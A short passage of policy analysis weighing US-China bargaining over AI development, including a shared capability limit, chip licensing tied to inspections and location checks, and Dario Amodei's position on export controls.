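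China's complaint about containment is partly propaganda, since China also restricts exports and bargains hard over them. But a deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead, which gives China a real reason to refuse it. A shared capability limit like OpenAI's would be more attractive to Beijing, because Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached it while American developers had to wait. For the same reason, it would be harder to sell in Washington.

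As part of the bargain, the United States could license more chips for Chinese data centres that accepted inspectors and location checks. China would get compute that it now has to rent or smuggle, and inspectors would have a better idea of where its chips were, but the American lead would shrink. Amodei wants to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out that trade.
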